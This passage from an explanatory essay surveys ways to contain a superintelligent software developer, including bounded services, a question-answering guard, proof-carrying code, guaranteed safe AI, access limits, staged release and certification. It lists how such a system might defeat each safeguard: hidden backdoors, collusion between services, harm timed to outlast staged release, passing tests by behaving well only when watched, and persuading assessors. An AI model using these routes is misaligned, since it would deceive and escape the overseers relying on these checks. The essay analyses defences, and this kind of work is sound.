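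Human developers also cause large outages. CrowdStrike's, which crashed 8.5 million computers, is still among the largest on record. A fair comparison would count failures per change at equal levels of access, and would also compare the worst failures on each side. For some kinds of work, agents might already cause fewer failures per change than people do. Their worst failures are harder to judge from experience, because human developers work at different companies, mostly make different mistakes and can lose their access within minutes. The CrowdStrike outage was also an accident that no engineer there was trying to prolong, so it doesn't show how bad a deliberate one could be.

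## Ways to delegate development while limiting the damage

A company can revoke a human developer's access within minutes and repair most of what the developer did. Several proposals aim to make a superintelligent developer as easy to contain. Some restrict the system itself or its access, some restrict which of its programs people accept, and others put legal duties on whoever uses it. Most of these limits weaken as the system becomes more capable than the people who enforce them.

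### Separate services instead of one agent

Superintelligent work may not require a superintelligent agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a large collection of AI services, each doing one bounded task. Its main example is translation, which a system could do better than any human without having plans for anything else. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the technology could keep improving without any single system rewriting itself.

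At the bank, one service might turn the complaint about double payments into a specification, a second could write the code, and a third could check it for faults. None would have access to the bank's network. Drexler argues that limiting the information and resources that pass between services also limits what each can do, and that people can easily disrupt collusion between them. A service that hid a backdoor to the bank's servers in its code would need the fault-checking service to overlook it.

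This works only if the job can be split into independent parts. The timing fault in the duplicate check arose between two servers, so a service that saw only one of them would have missed it. Services that see more of the system find more faults, but they also become more like a general developer. Separation can also fail, as it did when about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up a message board. Those agents came from one company, and more varied systems might cooperate less readily.

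Drexler himself writes that services would reduce the problem of controlling AI agents without solving it. Someone could also use services to help build a dangerous agent, perhaps just by connecting several and leaving them to run.

### An AI that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to have no agency. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training rewards good explanations, not results in the world. To keep it from steering events through its answers, people could ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist.

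Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to that solution. This claim is theoretical, and nobody has built such a system at this scale.

The Scientist AI could also guard an ordinary agent. Before the bank's agent changed anything, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the change if the estimate was above a limit. If the agent made 10,000 changes a day and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the bank could expect three or four harmful changes a year. If the guard's estimates were ten times too low, the bank could expect about 37. A much more capable agent might also divide a harmful plan into steps that each looked safe, so the guard would have to understand the whole plan about as well as the agent did.

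A common objection is that useful development needs action and feedback. Carlini's agents built their compiler by running it, seeing what broke and trying again. Someone could run each test for the Scientist AI and report the result, but 2,000 tests at five minutes each would take 167 hours. Automating that step would make the question-answering system part of an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen argued more broadly in 2016 that systems that choose their own actions and experiments will outperform those that don't, so users will want agents.

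Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilities are enough to choose good experiments, without an agent trained to pursue a goal. For software, a simple script could run the suggested test on an isolated computer and return the result. The combined system would still act, but only inside that computer, so the harm it could do would depend mostly on how well the computer was isolated.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

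People can also leave the developer unrestricted but be strict about which programs they run. *Proof-Carrying Code* (George Necula, 1997) describes how to accept a program without trusting its author.

1. The user sets a policy. For example, the program may read only the orders it receives, write only to the payments table and never open a network connection.
2. The developer supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
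3. The user's computer works out from the program itself what the proof must establish, so the developer can't attach a valid proof of something else.
4. A small checker tests the proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid.

If somebody alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Peter Lee had tried the method in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that sort network messages inside an operating system. The computer had to check each proof only once, which took a few milliseconds.

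This protection doesn't weaken as the developer gets cleverer, as long as the checker has no faults and the policy covers what matters. A policy that covers only memory and networks would still allow a program to pay the wrong person. Hickey adds a check for specifications that are too weak. A separate AI agent writes concrete examples from the plain-language request and then has to prove that the specification implies them. This would catch some omissions, but not a case missing from both the request and the second agent's examples.

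The computer must also behave as the proof assumes. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change data in neighbouring rows. A program could therefore obey every rule about which memory it may write to and still alter data elsewhere. A superintelligence might know of physical effects like this that no human has discovered.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending proofs to machines. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

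*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and err on the side of caution. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

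Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide such guarantees. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A self-driving car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Such a record is therefore weaker evidence than Dalrymple and colleagues imply when they suggest that the car probably fails less often than that. It would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident. A deceptive system could also pass tests by behaving well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

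### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the harm people fear happens in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the program, but not a short circuit or a bad landing. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

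Biology is even harder. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a given DNA sequence is harmless, and that the data needed to start such a simulation would be as hard to get as the model itself.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied that a model can be conservative without being exact. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement with a backup controller. To illustrate, suppose a heated tank must never go above 50 degrees. The world model contains only upper limits on warming, which are 3 degrees a minute while the AI controls the tank and 2 more degrees in total after a simple backup takes over. The backup can therefore keep the tank within the limit if it takes over at 48 degrees or below. The AI may continue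 for another minute if the tank is at 45 or below, and otherwise the backup takes over. This keeps the tank safe without anyone having to predict its exact temperature or understand the AI.

Ammann proposes a monitor that would switch to the backup when it notices that the model is wrong, for example when a valve sticks and the tank warms by 6 degrees in a minute. This works if the tank was at 40 degrees, because it reaches only 46. If it was at 45, it has already reached 51, which is above the safe limit. The method can therefore tolerate some surprises, but only if the tank is kept far enough below that limit.

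Such limits are much harder to find for people. A guarantee against manipulation would need a cautious model of human psychology, and one commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build one. Ammann doesn't present the approach as a remedy for every risk from AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomes verified software but thinks it can't replace other safety work. He also thinks anyone who used it instead of general AI would be uncompetitive.

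AI might help build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model in a form people can verify, and that correct the model as they act. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions aren't enough. Errors in what a system observes, remembers or values can still lead to unsafe decisions, and may persist when the model is updated.

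Dickson's objection is strongest for bodies and societies. It is weaker for much of software development, where programs interact mostly with other programs that follow exact rules. Guaranteeing that a payment program never pays the same order twice requires modeling the bank's servers and network, which is difficult but far easier than modeling a human body.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

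Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to research on these ideas. When its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, ARIA planned for advanced AI to help run systems such as energy networks through a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

In November 2025 ARIA changed course and dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses in the physical world. Ammann, now the programme's director, wrote in its revised plan of May 2026, also titled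 *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The programme now builds tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce proofs, and it is applying these tools to cybersecurity first. Since 4 September 2026, ARIA has invited teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack the components. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

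A firewall that survived these attacks would be good evidence that AI can make verified components affordable. It would provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper could contain a superintelligence, which was closer to the programme's original aim. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Limits on access

Banks can restrict what a developer can access without waiting for that research. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two principles that security engineers still use. *Least privilege* means giving every program and user only the access that the job requires. *Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys for an important action, so that no person or program can take it alone. The table applies these principles and three other common practices to the bank.

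| Practice | What the bank needs | What it stops | How a far abler developer might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent that can edit a copy of the program but can't reach live data, backups or logs | Accidents like the deletion at PocketOS | Break into the network, or hide the harm in the payment program, which has to be able to move money |
| Separate approval | Someone else who holds the key to deployment and has time to refuse | Changes that one agent makes alone | Write a change whose harm the approver can't see |
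| Staged release | A way to update a few machines first and watch them | Faults that appear early | Delay the harm until every machine has the update |
| Tested backups | Copies that the agent can't alter, and regular practice at restoring them | Sudden loss of data | Corrupt the records slowly, so that the backups contain the same errors |
| Manual fallback | A separate older system and staff who still practise using it | Complete dependence on the new system | Be so useful that the bank stops paying for the alternative |

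Separate approval works best when the approver makes different mistakes from the developer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the engineering rule that two independent safeguards that each fail once in n cases will both fail only once in n². Two independent reviewers who each miss one bad change in 100 would both miss one in 10,000. Two copies of the same AI model might miss the same bad changes, in which case the second copy would add very little.

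If the software fails, staff working manually can keep only the most urgent work going. The bank handles 1,000 payments a minute. If a trained clerk can process one a minute, 50 clerks could handle 5% of the normal volume. That might be enough to pay hospitals and wages, if somebody had decided beforehand which payments to process first.

### What staged release catches

Suppose the bank's software supplier updates its customers' machines at noon on three consecutive days: 1% on Monday, another 9% on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. It stops updating as soon as machines begin to fail. How much this helps depends on when the fault appears.

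| When the fault appears | Machines with the update when the first ones fail | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes after installation | 1% | The supplier stops, and the other 99% never get the fault |
| 30 hours after installation | 10% | The supplier stops, and has 24 hours to repair the second group before it fails too |
| 100 days after installation | 100% | The second group fails a day after the first, and the rest a day later |
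| On a date 100 days later | 100% | All the machines fail together |

The file that CrowdStrike released in July 2024 crashed machines almost at once, so releasing it to 1% of machines first would probably have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Smaller stages would have exposed the fault in Microsoft's gateway fix only if one of them had included traffic as heavy as November's.

Small organisations learn less from the first stage. If a fault stops one server in a hundred each day, a supplier with a million machines will notice it immediately. A bank with 200 servers would have only two in its first stage, so it would have a 2% chance of seeing a failure on the first day.

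Staged release protects well against many honest mistakes, but a developer that wanted to cause harm could get past it by making its program wait. The bank could set the clocks on some test machines a year ahead, which might expose a program that was waiting for a date, but the program could wait for something else, such as a particular payment.

### Certification and legal duties

Aviation regulators have long restricted which software can be used where a mistake could kill people. The main standard, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check many of them.

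Engineers must trace all of this software back to a requirement. A backdoor would then appear as code that nobody asked for, unless the developer disguised it as something useful. They must also test that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the bank's three conditions (same payee, same amount, within 60 seconds), one test payment meets all three, and three others each fail a different one. The program passes if it holds only the payment that meets all three.

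The standard is based mostly on how people made the software, because some failures are too rare to test for. Regulators generally want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Careful engineering is reasonable evidence of safety when honest humans write the program, but a superintelligence might produce perfect paperwork for a program with a hidden flaw.

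The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most products with software that companies sell in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also build security into their products and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They remain responsible even if an AI wrote the code, which gives them a reason to check it. But fining a manufacturer can't undo a failure that has already spread, and the Act generally doesn't cover software that a bank writes only for its own use.

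A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used safety cases for decades, and OpenAI proposed them for AI in September 2026. The bank's safety case might claim that no agent can deploy code without human approval, and support this with the permission list and the results of attempts to break in. An assessor would need enough access and skill to find any weak point in the argument, and enough authority to refuse approval. If the superintelligence helped write the argument, it might also be better than anyone else at persuading the assessor.

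Tegmark would make this burden of proof a legal requirement. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

### The case for not building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no available safeguard would be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what aims result. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure to control a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. They want an international treaty against building superintelligence, with monitoring of even quite small collections of advanced AI chips.

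Developers can practise using safeguards on weaker systems, and OpenAI learned a good deal from the Hugging Face attack. But a safeguard that works on every system that would probably get caught resisting it could still fail on the first system able to resist without much risk of being caught.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Estimates of the danger are personal judgements and vary widely. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Tegmark thinks an unrestricted race would probably end in a loss of control within a few decades.

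Opponents of delay point out that people would die during the wait. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it was built. If a one-year delay lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, it would still save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would need the delay to remove only about a fourteenth of it. At 0.1%, even removing the whole risk would not save enough lives to justify a year's delay. The comparison leaves out future generations and assumes that people would use the extra year to make the technology safer.

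A ban might also sacrifice fewer benefits than this suggests, because many don't require a superintelligence. Melanie Mitchell told CBS News about AI's contributions to weather forecasting and drug design, which came from much weaker systems. AI models with roughly human skill are already finding hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Drexler's bounded services might provide more such benefits, if lawmakers could define the difference between a very good service and a forbidden system.

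Competition is a harder problem. If one country stopped while others continued, it would lose its influence over the technology and might not make anyone safer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that covers everyone. Inspectors could look for large data centres by their power use and specialised chips, but better software would let developers use fewer chips, making their data centres harder to find. If the software became twice as efficient every year, after five years 1,000 chips could do work that once required 32,000. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on chips or restrict research into more efficient software.
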